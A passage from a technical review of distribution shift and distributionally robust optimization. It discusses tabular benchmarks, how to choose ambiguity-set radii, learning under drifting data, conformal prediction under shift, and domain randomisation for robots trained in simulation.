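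Gardner and colleagues tentatively concluded instead that covariate shift may explain much of the gap that remains after accounting for the change in label frequencies. Their measure of concept shift compares a network's internal responses to source and target inputs without using target labels, so it cannot detect a change in how labels depend on inputs. Liu and colleagues have stronger evidence on this point, though their source-target pairs come from only a few datasets.

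The two groups also seem to disagree about whether good source accuracy predicts good target accuracy. In TableShift the correlation was 0.81, but that figure pools all the tasks, and an easy task tends to be easy in both places. Liu and colleagues tested whether, within a single pair of places, the models that do better on the source also do better on the target. They trained 22 kinds of model with 200 settings each. The last column shows the share of the variation in target accuracy that a linear fit on source accuracy explains.

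| Task and shift | Fall in accuracy | Share due to concept shift | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, younger to older Californians | 11.2 points | 0% | 84% |
| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 points | 13% | 75% |
| Income, California to South Dakota | 9.9 points | 65% | 50% |
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 points | 89% | 19% |
| Traffic accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 points | 60% | 4% |

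Liu and colleagues built the shift in the first row artificially, because natural shifts that were mainly covariate shift were hard to find. When concept shift was large, source accuracy was a poor guide to which model to use, and the ranking of the methods changed from one pair to the next. DRO's results varied widely with its settings.

A fall in accuracy can also mean that the target is harder for every model. Liu and colleagues therefore computed a relative form of excess loss:

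relative regret = (target error of the source-trained model / lowest target error any allowed model can reach) − 1

If the source-trained model is wrong on 30% of the target and the best possible model on 20%, the relative regret is 50%. Liu and colleagues found small relative regret when they trained on the largest demographic group and tested on the smallest in several popular datasets, including Adult and COMPAS, which the reweighting tests described earlier also used. A robust method has little excess loss to remove in such data.

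### What a missing variable can do

In the shift from California to Puerto Rico, adding a column for English proficiency to the census records probably helped more than any robust method would have. With this column, an XGBoost model's accuracy rose from 71.4% to 79.7% in Puerto Rico and barely changed in California, so the gap between the two shrank from 10.3 percentage points to 2.1.

A missing column can cause concept shift. In a hypothetical example, 60% of graduates who speak English well have a high income, compared with 20% of other graduates, and these rates are the same everywhere. If 90% of graduates in one place speak English well, 56% of graduates there have a high income. In another place, where only 20% speak English well, 28% have a high income. If the data has no column for English skills, the relationship between having a degree and income differs between the two places,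 which is concept shift. Adding the column leaves only a shift in the inputs.

To find out where such a column might help, Liu and colleagues trained one model on data from each place and looked for the groups on which the two models disagreed most. For California and Puerto Rico, these were mainly college-educated women over 30 in full-time professional or managerial jobs. An analyst can then look for a missing variable that matters to this group, or collect more target records from it. This method requires some labelled target data, which the learners in TableShift did not have.

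*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) describes another way to use outside knowledge. A language model turns each record into a list of numbers that reflects what the columns mean. The user can also add facts about the target place. The tests cover 7,650 shifts between places in three census datasets.

### The 2026 benchmark

Liu and colleagues expanded their study in *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (2026), with Tianyu Wang as first author. It covers eight datasets, 172 source-target pairs, 45 methods and 90,000 combinations of method and settings. Robust methods did no better than ordinary ones. Model type and tuning affected performance more than the choice of ambiguity set or its radius did.

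On the nine shared tasks in TableShift, replacing the ordinary network with CatBoost raised target accuracy by 2.3 points, while adding DRO to the network changed it by less than 0.2. Researchers usually add DRO to neural networks because group DRO and similar methods adjust the model in small, smooth steps, which decision trees do not allow. A user who chooses such a method may therefore give up a better type of model. In an earlier comparison of more than 340,000 configurations on eight datasets, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt found that ordinary tree models did well across demographic groups, even compared with methods designed to protect those groups.

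### Whether real shifts resemble the assumed worst case

DRO should help most when the real target distribution is similar to the worst one in the ambiguity set. Slides for *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* describe the choice of ambiguity set as arbitrary and driven mainly by mathematical convenience. Li and colleagues warn that real shifts are often not in the worst-case direction.

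The TableShift results allow a rough check for free reweighting. If the share of one label changes from p to q, the chi-squared divergence between source and target is at least

(q − p)² / (p · (1 − p))

A chi-squared ball must have at least this radius to contain the target. The earlier formula gives the worst-case error at this radius, and the table shows the results for CatBoost.

| Task | Minimum radius | Source error | Worst-case error at that radius | Actual target error |
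|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.02 | 12.3% | 16.9% | 16.7% |
| Income | 0.03 | 16.8% | 23.0% | 18.6% |
| High blood pressure | 0.14 | 33.0% | 50.5% | 40.1% |
| Public health insurance | 0.98 | 18.6% | 57.1% | 31.0% |
| Pupils' answers | 0.31 | 5.7% | 18.7% | 41.6% |

For diabetes, the real shift was almost as harmful as the worst one. CatBoost was only slightly more accurate than a model that always answers "no", so most of its mistakes were on people with diabetes, who were more common in the target. For health insurance, the worst case was far too pessimistic, because the model was right about most of the people who became more common in the target. A ball that contained the target would have to be at least as large, and its worst case would be at least as bad.

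For pupils' answers, a radius based on the change in label frequencies, meaning how often pupils answer correctly, would have been much too small. The model's error of 41.6% at the new schools is possible only in a ball with a radius of about 2.4 or more, nearly eight times the minimum in the table.

### Choosing a radius for the comparison

The result of comparing DRO with ordinary training depends on how the researchers chose DRO's radius. Choosing it by accuracy on held-out source data, as in TableShift, favours a small radius, for the reason given earlier. The comparison is then mostly between ordinary training and a version of DRO that guards against only small shifts.

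The insurance task may be an example. The share of people with public insurance rose from 22% in the source to 64% in the target, the largest change in label frequency in the benchmark. One version of group DRO treats the two labels as its groups, so it should suit this kind of shift. Yet its accuracy fell from 77.6% on the source to 36.4% on the target, exactly the scores of a model that predicts that nobody has public insurance. Settings that balanced performance across the two labels would probably have had lower source accuracy, so the tuning rule may have rejected them.

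The source dataset may also be too small to distinguish between settings that perform very differently on the target. The home equity task had only 278 source records for validation and 278 for testing. On the source test, a model that predicted everyone would repay classified five more borrowers correctly than CatBoost. On the target, its accuracy was 43.1%, compared with 58.2% for CatBoost.

Choosing the radius on labelled target data has the opposite bias, in favour of DRO. The candidates usually include a radius of zero, or one close to it, so apart from chance errors, DRO can only match or beat ordinary training. This choice also relies on labels that the learner would not have in practice, or could put to better use. In the two-group example, group B's share is 10% in the source and 30% in the target. With 50 labelled target records, a learner choosing between predictions of 0.1 and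 0.3 would pick 0.3 more than nine times out of ten. But it could instead skip DRO and predict B's share among those 50 records, which would cut its average excess loss from 0.04 to about 0.004.

A compromise is to hold out one part of the source at a time, such as a school or region, and choose the radius that works best on the held-out parts. This tests the model on a shift without using target data. It requires several distinct parts, and it works only if the target differs from them in roughly the way they differ from one another, as with the estimates from Michigan cities.

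In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz showed how much these choices matter for image classifiers. They compared all three ways of choosing settings on seven image datasets, giving every method a similar amount of tuning. Earlier papers had reported steady progress over ordinary training, but when they tuned ordinary training carefully, it performed as well as the best specialised methods. They argued that a method is incomplete unless its inventors specify how to choose its settings, and that researchers who use target data to choose them should say so.

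Later benchmarks have mostly supported their conclusion. Gardner and colleagues adopted the source-validation rule from this study and found no consistent advantage for robust methods on tabular data. Liu and colleagues found that even a small labelled validation set from the target helped considerably, and they recommend thinking more about collecting data or variables before trying a new algorithm. These results show that the usual ways of choosing DRO's radius, which use no knowledge of the target, have not produced a reliable benefit. They do not show that DRO would fail with a well-chosen radius.

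### Shifts that the benchmarks do not contain

A benchmark measures average performance over the shifts its makers collected. If the next shift is like those in TableShift, a user has good reason to start with a well-tuned tree model. The results are much less informative about rare shifts that cause very large losses, where the case for robust training is strongest.

Suppose one shift in 200 is of this kind. If the 172 pairs in the 2026 study were independent draws from all the shifts that occur, the study would have a 42% chance of including none. The real chance is higher, because the pairs come from only eight datasets and many involve the same places. Even if one did appear, it would hardly affect an average over 172 pairs.

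Duan and colleagues use the online shop's failed churn model to argue for DRO. Before October 2012, the shop could have built a benchmark by comparing customers from different months or states. None of those comparisons would have included a "buy one, get two free" promotion, so the shop could not have used them to test whether DRO would help when the promotion began.

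## Data that drift over time

Many learners keep receiving data while they are in use. Shops, lenders and weather forecasters, for example, eventually find out how their predictions turned out. If the data change gradually, the target is today's distribution and the source is a mixture of past ones, so recent records provide some information about the size of the shift. The learner's assumption about that size determines how far back its training data go.

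### How many past observations to use

Suppose a shop wants to know what share of its customers now choose express delivery, and the true share moves by up to Δ with each order. If the shop averages the last r orders, its error is at most about

1/√r + Δ · r

The first term is the sampling error, which shrinks as the window grows. The second is the drift error, which grows with the window because the oldest orders come from a distribution up to Δ · r away from today's. The sum is lowest at r = (1/(2Δ))^(2/3). The table shows what happens when Δ is 0.001 but the shop assumes a different value.

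| Assumed drift per order | Window | Sampling error | Drift error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 (a tenth of the true drift) | 292 | 0.06 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| 0.001 (correct) | 63 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| 0.01 (ten times the true drift) | 14 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.28 |

The over-aggressive shop relies on outdated orders, and the over-conservative one discards orders that would still have been useful. The first mistake is worse here, because underestimating the drift by a large factor k makes the error grow roughly as k^(2/3), while overestimating it by the same factor makes the error grow only as k^(1/3).

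The same trade-off applies to classifiers. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, describe a line of research from the 1990s in which the sampling error is √(ν/r), where ν is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class of models is. The best window gives an error proportional to (ν · Δ)^(1/3), and no method given only Δ can improve on that rate. When the drift is eight times slower, the window can be four times as long and the error halves. But these methods required an upper bound on Δ in advance, which Mazzetto and Upfal consider unrealistic.

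### Choosing the window without knowing the drift

Their algorithm finds a window from the data alone:

1. Start with the most recent observation.
2. Compare the current window with one twice as long.
3. If the two differ by no more than four times the sampling error allowed for the shorter window, switch to the longer one and repeat.
4. If they differ by more, stop and keep the shorter one.

The difference is the gap between two averages for the shop, but for a classifier it is the largest gap between any one model's error rates on the two windows, taken over all models in the class. The learner can find this gap by reversing the labels in the newer half of the longer window and training on the result. If some model fits both the older labels and the reversed newer ones well, the relation between inputs and labels has changed.

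The algorithm only has to determine whether doubling the window would help. It does not estimate the drift at each time step, and could not do so from one observation per step, because a single order shows whether one customer chose express delivery, not what share of customers were choosing it at that moment. Doubling the window lowers the sampling error by a known amount and raises the drift error by no more than the difference between the average distributions in the two windows. The algorithm can estimate that difference because each window holds at least r observations. Drift too small to detect is no larger than a multiple of the sampling error, so it does limited harm.

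Mazzetto and Upfal prove that, with high probability, the resulting error is at most a constant times

the minimum, over windows r, of (1/√r + the largest distance between today's distribution and any in the last r steps + √(log log r / r))

Apart from the constant and the last term, this matches what a learner could guarantee if the drift were known in advance and it chose the best window. The last term arises because the drift is unknown, and it is small, since the double logarithm of a million is below 3. For classifiers, they also prove that no algorithm can improve on this guarantee by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

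The guarantee adapts to the drift that occurs. If the share stops moving and the shop has 100,000 orders, the algorithm will usually extend its window to 65,536 of them, which gives a sampling error of 0.004. A shop that still assumes a drift of 0.001 uses 63 orders and has a sampling error of 0.13. The algorithm can also exploit changes that cancel out. If the share alternates between 30% and 30.1%, it moves by 0.001 with every order but is never more than 0.001 from today's value, so very old orders remain useful, although a method that adds up the individual steps would discard them.

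The constant matters in practice, however. Suppose the shop has a true drift of 0.001 in one direction, the allowed sampling error is 1/√r, and we ignore chance differences between the windows. The comparison stops at a window of 512 orders, where the total error is 0.56. This is about three times the best possible error, and worse than the error from assuming a tenth of the true drift. Allowing a difference no larger than the sampling error would stop the comparison at 256 orders, with an error of 0.32, but the proof does not cover that version. The algorithm's main advantage is that the same rule works for fast drift, slow drift and no drift, though it does not necessarily pick the ideal window for any of them.

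The learner also has to know how fast the sampling error shrinks. This is difficult for an online retailer estimating each product's share of sales, because the usual formula depends on the number of products, which keeps changing. Mazzetto (2024), in *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions*, estimates the sampling error from recent sales instead. If a catalogue lists 10,000 products but 100 of them account for nearly all sales, the error after 10,000 sales is close to √(100/10,000) = 0.1, whereas the usual formula gives √(10,000/10,000) = 1. A learner using the usual formula would mistake much real drift for noise and keep its window too long.

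### Repeated choices with changing rewards

In a bandit problem, such as choosing which letters to send voters, the learner collects no data on actions it has abandoned, so it can't tell if one of them improves. A campaign that stopped sending one kind of letter would not find out if voters became more likely to respond to it.

Omar Besbes, Yonatan Gur and Assaf Zeevi showed in 2014 that if average rewards change by a total of V over T rounds, the smallest achievable loss, compared with always taking the currently best action, grows as V^(1/3) · T^(2/3). Per round this is (V/T)^(1/3), the same cube root of the drift as for classifiers. With a total change of 10 over 10,000 rounds, the loss is about 0.1 per round, ignoring constants. Their method required V as an input. In 2019 Yifang Chen, Chung-Wei Lee, Haipeng Luo and Chen-Yu Wei achieved the same rate without this input, apart from logarithmic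 factors. Their algorithm interrupts its normal choices at random for test periods of different lengths, and restarts if the rewards no longer match its records.

### Prediction sets sized from past errors

A learner can also use its past errors to set how much uncertainty it reports. Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers, sized to contain the correct answer with a stated probability called the coverage.

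Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, apply conformal prediction to an image classifier with 1,000 possible labels. They take 1,000 labelled images not used in training and score each one as one minus the probability that the classifier assigned to the correct label. For 90% coverage, the threshold is the 901st lowest score. The prediction set for a new image includes every label whose score is no higher than the threshold. If the new image comes from the same distribution as these 1,000, the score of its correct label is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so the set includes that label at least 90% of the time.

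Without a shift, the sets averaged 1.8 labels, with 90.1% coverage. But that coverage is an average over many random samples of 1,000 images, and only 55% of the samples reached 90% coverage. Raising the threshold so that about nine in ten samples reached it increased the average set to 2.0 labels. This corrects only for sampling error. When Long and colleagues added noise to the new images, the standard method's coverage fell to 87% at the lowest noise level and 50% at the highest.

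To allow for a shift, the user supplies two numbers. The first, η, is the most that an ordinary score may rise. The second, ρ, is the share of scores that may change by any amount. The threshold becomes

the quantile of past scores at level (0.90 + sampling allowance + ρ), plus η

If a share ρ of the new scores could take any value, the threshold must cover an extra share ρ of the old scores. The other new scores may each have risen by η, so the threshold must also rise by η. With 1,000 images, one simple allowance for sampling error is 0.034. Adding this to a ρ of 0.02 moves the threshold from the 90th percentile of past scores to about the 95th, and an η of 0.002 then raises it by 0.002.

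With the same sampling allowance, the level passes 100% once ρ exceeds about 0.065, so the set includes all 1,000 labels. Even with unlimited calibration data, no useful set can guarantee 90% coverage if 10% of the scores may change arbitrarily.

The table shows results for slightly blurred images, where the target coverage was 90%.

| Method | Average coverage | Median number of labels | Trials in which every set held all 1,000 labels |
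|---|---|---|---|
| No allowance for shift | 87.4% | 1.8 | 0% |
| η and ρ, aiming for 90% on average | 90.7% | 2.5 | 0% |
| η only, with a sampling allowance | 94.8% | 4.4 | 3% |
| η and ρ, with a sampling allowance | 96.0% | 6.8 | 0% |
| η and ρ, with a DRO radius for sampling error | 96.7% | 10.7 | 34% |

The first method misses the correct label too often. The last ranks first on coverage alone, but in a third of the trials its sets were useless because they included every label. Scores cannot exceed 1, so this happens when a fixed radius is added to a threshold that is already near 1.

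These results also depend on knowing the shift. Long and colleagues chose η and ρ so that the method in the second row reached 90% coverage on the most mildly corrupted images. Choosing them this way requires labelled images from the target. On more heavily corrupted images, the same values allowed for too little shift, and every method lost coverage.

Their test on recorded traffic shows the same two mistakes. The learner predicts where a vehicle will be in six seconds and draws a circle around that point. Circles sized on vehicles driving straight ahead had a radius of about 20 metres and contained only 67% of the vehicles that were turning. An allowance of 8 metres restored coverage to 92%, with a radius of 31 metres. Allowing every prediction error to grow by 5 metres and another 5% of errors to change arbitrarily gave 97% coverage, but it increased the radius to 37 metres, which leaves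 a driver or a planning program much less room to move. Changing the city from Boston to Singapore barely affected the errors, so any allowance for that shift would have enlarged the circles for no benefit.

### Adjusting the set after each outcome

Long and colleagues call the estimation of the allowance from data an open problem. When outcomes arrive one after another, the learner can avoid estimating it and simply widen its sets after a miss. *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes the standard way to do this, adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021. The learner takes its threshold at level 1 − α of the past scores, and changes α after each outcome. For a target miss rate of 10%,

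new α = old α + λ · (0.1 − miss)

where miss is 1 if the set missed the outcome and 0 otherwise. The step size λ controls the speed of adjustment. With λ = 0.01, a miss lowers α by 0.009 and widens the next set, while a hit raises α by 0.001 and allows a narrower one. Nine hits cancel one miss, so α stays level when the learner misses one time in ten.

The long-run miss rate approaches 10% however the data change. Once α reaches zero, the set includes every outcome, so the learner cannot miss and α rises again. Once it reaches 1, the set is empty and the learner must miss, so α falls. Therefore α never moves more than λ outside the range from 0 to 1. Its total change is λ times the sum of (0.1 − miss) over all steps, so after T steps that started from α = 0.1,

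the gap between the actual miss rate and 10% is at most (0.9 + λ) / (λ · T)

With λ = 0.01, the gap is less than one percentage point after 10,000 outcomes. The guarantee needs no assumption about the data, but it does not control when the misses happen. A learner could miss repeatedly after every sudden change and make up for it with needlessly wide sets later.

Choosing the step size λ means guessing how fast the data change. Choosing a small λ assumes slow change and risks missed coverage. Suppose α is 0.1 when a change occurs and every set then misses. With λ = 0.001, the learner's sets widen to include every possible outcome only after 112 misses. With λ = 0.1, they do so after two. But choosing a λ this large assumes fast change and risks sets too wide to use. Two misses in a row also happen by chance when nothing has changed, and each time the next nine sets would include everything.

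### Radii learned from past errors

The same feedback can set the radius of an ambiguity set. Guo (2026), in *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trained a neural network to choose a portfolio's Wasserstein radius from recent returns and market volatility. After each day, the method compares the radius with the size of the forecast error and applies a penalty of

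- 0.9 for each unit by which the radius was too small
- 0.1 for each unit by which it was too large

If the error was 30, the penalty is 9 for a radius of 20 and 1 for a radius of 40. The average penalty is lowest when the radius exceeds the error on 90% of days. A separate term penalises the size of the radius to stop it from growing unnecessarily. A penalty of 0.05 per unit of radius, on the same scale, would lower the intended coverage from 90% to 85%. The training also penalises abrupt day-to-day changes in the radius, which steadies it but delays its response to a sudden shift.

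Guo tested the method on 20 large American companies over 515 trading days. The learned radius covered the forecast error on only 76% of days. Guo attributes the shortfall partly to the penalty on large radii, but coverage was still 75% without that penalty. Errors may have been larger in the test period than in the training years. When Guo removed the penalties for misjudging the error, the radius fell to 1 and covered none of the errors, and the portfolio lost about 11% a year instead of gaining 26%. With a fixed radius chosen on validation data, which was nearly 50% larger than the average learned radius, the portfolio gained 27%. The experiment supports using a radius, but it gives little evidence that adjusting the radius every day improves returns.

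*Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (Guo, 2026) shows that containing the true distribution and leading to good decisions are separate properties of an ambiguity set. Its method learns both the centre and the radius of a Wasserstein ball. It measures how far the learned centre is from the true distribution in simulated problems, where that distribution is known, and trains a second model to predict this distance. The predicted distance serves as the radius, which the method can then correct with conformal prediction. The table gives the results for 25,000 newsvendor problems with no drift, where the target was to contain the true distribution 95% of the time.

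| Ambiguity set | Contained the true distribution | Average radius | Average excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centred on past data, radius from resampling the data | 91.1% | 6.5 | 0.68 |
| Learned centre and radius | 95.6% | 10.0 | 1.22 |
| The same, with conformal correction | 95.5% | 10.0 | 1.22 |
| Learned centre, fixed radius | 99.1% | 26.6 | 1.22 |

The sets that contained the truth more often led to worse decisions, so a learner that used containment to choose among them would have chosen a worse set. In this version of the newsvendor problem, the radius does not affect the order quantity, for the reason given in the section on stock, so the difference comes entirely from the learned centre.

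Learned radii also became unreliable when conditions differed from those in training. In another simulation with a 95% target, Guo compared a set centred on past data with one centred on a forecast for current conditions, and applied conformal correction to both.

| Conditions in the test | Centred on past data | Centred on the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Within the range seen in training | 95.3% | 94.7% |
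| Below that range | 95.5% | 91.0% |
| Above that range | 95.5% | 76.2% |
| Forecasting model of the wrong form | 68.9% | 19.4% |

These percentages were computed with an approximate distance, which was off by about a quarter on average in ten separate cases where Guo also computed the exact one. That error is probably too small to explain the drop to 19.4%. A radius model learns how wrong the forecast tends to be under familiar conditions, so it gives little warning when the forecast fails in a new way.

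Drift also limits how much calibration data a learner can use. On real portfolios, Guo had 12 past periods for calibration. The conformal method needed the 13th smallest error for a 95% guarantee, but there were only 12 errors, so it returned an infinite radius. A finite radius requires at least 19 periods. If the periods are monthly, the oldest errors are more than a year and a half old and may no longer describe the market.

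Past errors can show the direction of a shift as well as its size. Zhou, Cucuzzella and Zhu (2026), in *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, check where past outcomes fell within the forecast distributions. If 30% of outcomes fell in a range that the forecasts gave a 10% probability, the forecasts put too little weight on that range. Their method corrects this by shifting the whole ambiguity set, whereas an ordinary ball would have to grow in every direction to include the true distribution. They report better decisions in simulations and in planning for power cuts. The correction assumes that new errors will resemble old ones, so it works better when the forecasts' bias is stable than when it keeps changing.

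### The delay after a sudden change

Guo compared three rules for setting the radius on a simulated sequence of 1,500 observations with one abrupt change and one gradual change. An adaptive rule of the kind Gibbs and Candès introduced took 123 observations to recover from the abrupt change. A rule that gives older errors steadily less weight took 292, and a fixed rule never recovered. Over the whole sequence, the sets contained the true distribution 94.9%, 94.7% and 59.3% of the time, respectively. The averages for the first two rules are almost identical, although the second took more than twice as long to recover. Guo simulated only one sequence, so the recovery times could differ considerably in another.

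With daily data, 123 observations take about four months to collect. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) attributes slow recovery in most existing methods to how they train or update their models, and proposes a faster method. But no update rule can remove the delay entirely, because a few bad outcomes after a change look the same as bad luck.

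In the express-delivery example, the sampling error after r orders is about 1/√r, so a learner needs at least about 1/J² orders to distinguish a jump of size J in the share from chance. That is about 25 orders for a jump of 20 percentage points and about 400 for one of 5 points. If the loss is the squared error, the excess loss is J² per order until the jump is detected. The total is about 1 in both cases, because the larger jump does more harm per order but is detected sooner. With the constants in Mazzetto and Upfal's proof, the window comparison would need about 1,600 orders to detect the jump of 20 points. A lower threshold would let the learner react sooner, but it would also cause more false alarms, after which the learner would discard good data.

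The delay is even longer when outcomes take time to arrive. The online shop, for example, had to wait a year to confirm that a customer had left. But it knew the launch date of its promotion, so it could have switched to a wider ambiguity set that day, with a radius fixed in advance, and narrowed the set as the outcomes came in.

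## Robots trained in simulation

A robot that learns by trial and error needs so much practice that real hardware would wear out or break. Engineers therefore often train its controller, the program that turns sensor readings into motor commands, in a physics simulator. The simulator supplies the source distribution, and the real robot's behaviour is the target. The two never match exactly, because the simulator uses estimates of friction, masses and delays and leaves out some physical effects. Roboticists call this mismatch the reality gap.

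A common remedy is domain randomisation. At the start of each practice run, the simulator draws new values for friction, mass and other properties from ranges the engineer has chosen, and the controller has to work under all of them. The width of the ranges is the assumed shift. If the width is zero, the controller trains under a single set of conditions, as in ordinary training. Unlike the online shop, which had no records from after its promotion, the engineer can generate as many runs as needed under any condition the simulator can represent, so it is easy to choose ranges that are far too wide.

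### Braking on a road of unknown friction

Suppose a car must always be able to stop within 20 metres. If the friction coefficient is μ and gravity is 9.81 m/s², the fastest safe speed is

v = √(2 · μ · 9.81 · 20)

The table shows what happens if the true friction is 0.6 but the controller drives at the fastest speed that would be safe at a different friction value.

| Friction the controller prepares for | Speed | Distance needed to stop |
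|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 17.7 m/s | 26.7 m |
| 0.6 (correct) | 15.3 m/s | 20 m |
| 0.2 | 8.9 m/s | 6.7 m |

The first controller is too aggressive and overshoots by 6.7 metres, while the last is too conservative and takes 73% longer than necessary on every journey.

### Average performance and worst-case performance

Domain randomisation normally maximises the controller's average score over the simulated conditions, whereas DRO would maximise its worst score. Suppose the simulator uses a friction of 0.6 in 95% of runs and 0.2 in the rest, and the score is the car's speed if it can stop in time and zero if it can't. Driving at 15.3 m/s has an average score of 14.6, so the average-case controller drives at that speed and crashes on every slippery road. The worst-case controller drives at 8.9 m/s everywhere. The average-case controller would slow down only if the score for a crash were below about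 −114 instead of zero.

The average-case controller also becomes cautious if slippery roads are common in the simulator. If every friction from 0.2 to 0.8 is equally likely, its best speed is 10.2 m/s, which is still too fast for a ninth of the range. The engineer therefore has to choose both the range of conditions and how often each one occurs in training.

*Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares domain randomization and worst-case control with a controller designed as if the engineer's best estimate were exact. In one example, a quantity grows by 5% per step without control, but the engineer estimates the growth at 1%. The best controller for that estimate removes 4.24% per step, so the quantity still grows by 0.76% per step, without limit. A worst-case controller designed for a range that includes the true growth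 rate removes enough to stop the growth.

More measurements improve the estimate and reduce the need for caution. Fujinami and colleagues therefore use the data to set a range that contains the true values with high probability and narrows as more data arrive. They prove that the excess cost of average-case training over this range eventually shrinks as fast as that of any method, apart from a constant factor. Their guarantee for worst-case control, which here means minimising the largest excess cost, is weaker by a factor that can be as large as the number of unknown parameters.

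In 500 simulated repetitions, the average-case and worst-case controllers both stabilised a system with fewer experiments than the controller that treated the estimate as exact. The average-case controller then improved faster than the worst-case one. The theory assumes that the simulator's equations are correct and only its parameter values are wrong, which is rarely true for a real robot.

### How memory reduces the need for caution

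The braking controllers must use one speed on every road because they can't tell how slippery a road is. A controller with memory could brake hard for a moment at a safe speed and record how quickly the car slows. The car can lose 5.9 m/s each second with a friction of 0.6, but only 2.0 m/s with a friction of 0.2. The controller could then drive at 15.3 m/s on the first road and 8.9 m/s on the second. Its average score would be 15.0 with no crashes, which is better than either single speed.

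Including a friction of 0.2 in the range has little downside for such a controller beyond the test braking. The controller learns the size of the shift as outcomes arrive, as some methods for drifting data do, but within seconds. It fails if it detects the conditions too late, for example if the only ice is around the next bend.

Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, tested how memory affects a robot arm that pushes a puck to a target. They randomised 95 properties, some very widely. The mass of each part of the arm, for instance, ranged from a quarter to four times its standard value.

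| Controller | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm | Real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, randomised training | 91% | 89% | 28 |
| No memory, but given the last eight states and actions | 87% | 70% | 20 |
| No memory, randomised training | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| No memory, no randomisation | 51% | 0% | 10 |

Randomisation clearly helps, but the benefit of memory is less certain because the difference between 89% and 67% is only about one and a half times its standard error. In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, Chen, Hu and Jin (2021) prove that a controller can transfer without any real training data under mild conditions. Their analysis also points to the importance of memory.

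In the puck task, success on the real arm depended heavily on which properties Peng and colleagues randomised in training. When they kept the time between actions fixed, the memory controller's success rate fell to 29%. Leaving out simulated sensor noise reduced it to 25%, while fixing the masses of the arm's parts reduced it only to 64%.

### Widening the range automatically

Choosing dozens of ranges by hand is slow. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at the AI company OpenAI automated the task:

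1. Start with a single simulated environment, based on measurements of the real robot.
2. Pick one property at random, set it to one end of its current range, and test the controller there.
3. After enough tests at that end, move it outwards if the average performance is above an upper threshold, or inwards if it is below a lower one.
4. Continue training on the new ranges and repeat.

They first tested the method on a simpler task, in which the hand had to turn a block to as many as 50 requested positions in a row without dropping it. The table shows each controller's average number of successes over 10 real trials. The widths are geometric averages calculated from the published entropies, which measure how spread out the simulated conditions are.

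| Ranges used in training | Typical width, relative to the narrowest | Successes in simulation | Successes on the real hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic, small | 1 | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| Chosen by hand | at most 1.7 | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic, medium | 2.1 | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| Automatic, large | 2.7 | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic, extra large | 3.3 | 45.0 | 16.0 |
| Automatic, largest | 3.6 | 46.7 | 32.0 |

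Performance on the real hand improved with every increase in range width, but the controllers with wider ranges had also trained for longer. The fairest comparison is between the controller with large automatic ranges and the one with hand-chosen ranges, because they had the same training time and settings. They did almost equally well in simulation, but the controller with automatic ranges was about five times as successful on the real hand.

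The Rubik's cube test was a sequence of 43 steps. The controller with the widest ranges completed at least half of the sequence in six of ten trials and all of it in two. The controller with hand-chosen ranges completed fewer than two steps on average.

All these controllers had memory, which may explain why such wide ranges didn't make them too cautious. In 10,000 simulated trials, the time taken to turn the whole cube over fell from about 5.6 seconds early in a trial to about 4 seconds later in it. When Akkaya and colleagues erased the controller's memory partway through, the next turns took longer again. They also trained a small network to predict from the memory whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. Its accuracy was close to chance at the start of a trial but soon rose above 80%.

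Tiboni, Klink and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization*, express the same idea as a single problem:

maximise: the entropy of the simulated conditions

subject to: the controller's probability of success being at least α

The user defines success, such as pushing a box to within 3 centimetres of a target, and chooses a minimum success rate α, which was 0.5 in the experiments. The method applies importance weighting to existing practice runs to estimate how often the controller would succeed under slightly wider ranges of conditions. It widens the ranges only while the estimate stays above α, and shifts towards easier conditions if success drops too low. OpenAI's method instead uses many of its runs to test the controller at the ends of the ranges.

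Tiboni and colleagues compared the methods on a real robot arm pushing a box whose centre of mass was unknown, with 30 trials each. Their method succeeded in 60% of trials, OpenAI's in 27%, and training without randomisation in 13%. Another automatic method succeeded in 47%, but with so few trials, its difference from 60% could be due to chance. Controllers trained on a fixed range covering all the conditions never succeeded. They had almost never succeeded in simulation either, so the range had made the task too hard to learn, which is a different problem from excessive caution. Starting with a narrow range and widening it gradually helps to avoid this.

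Neither method measures how far the real robot differs from the simulator. Suppose success in the braking example means the car can stop within 20 metres from a speed of at least 10 m/s, and the controller must always succeed. The range can then extend down to a friction of 0.255, whether real roads are sometimes more slippery than that or never fall below 0.5. Automatic widening finds the largest shift the controller can handle, which may be larger or smaller than the shift it will encounter.

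### How wide the range needs to be

Some robots need no randomisation. In *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, Xie, Da and colleagues (2020) trained a four-legged robot, the Laikago, in a single simulated environment, and it walked in the real world without further training. Adding randomisation reduced its top speed from 1.1 to 0.9 m/s.

An earlier team had failed to transfer controllers directly to the same model of robot. Xie and colleagues traced the difference to two design choices, an estimate of the body's velocity and soft control of the joints. When they removed the velocity estimate or made the joints stiffer, the controllers failed on the real robot even with randomisation.

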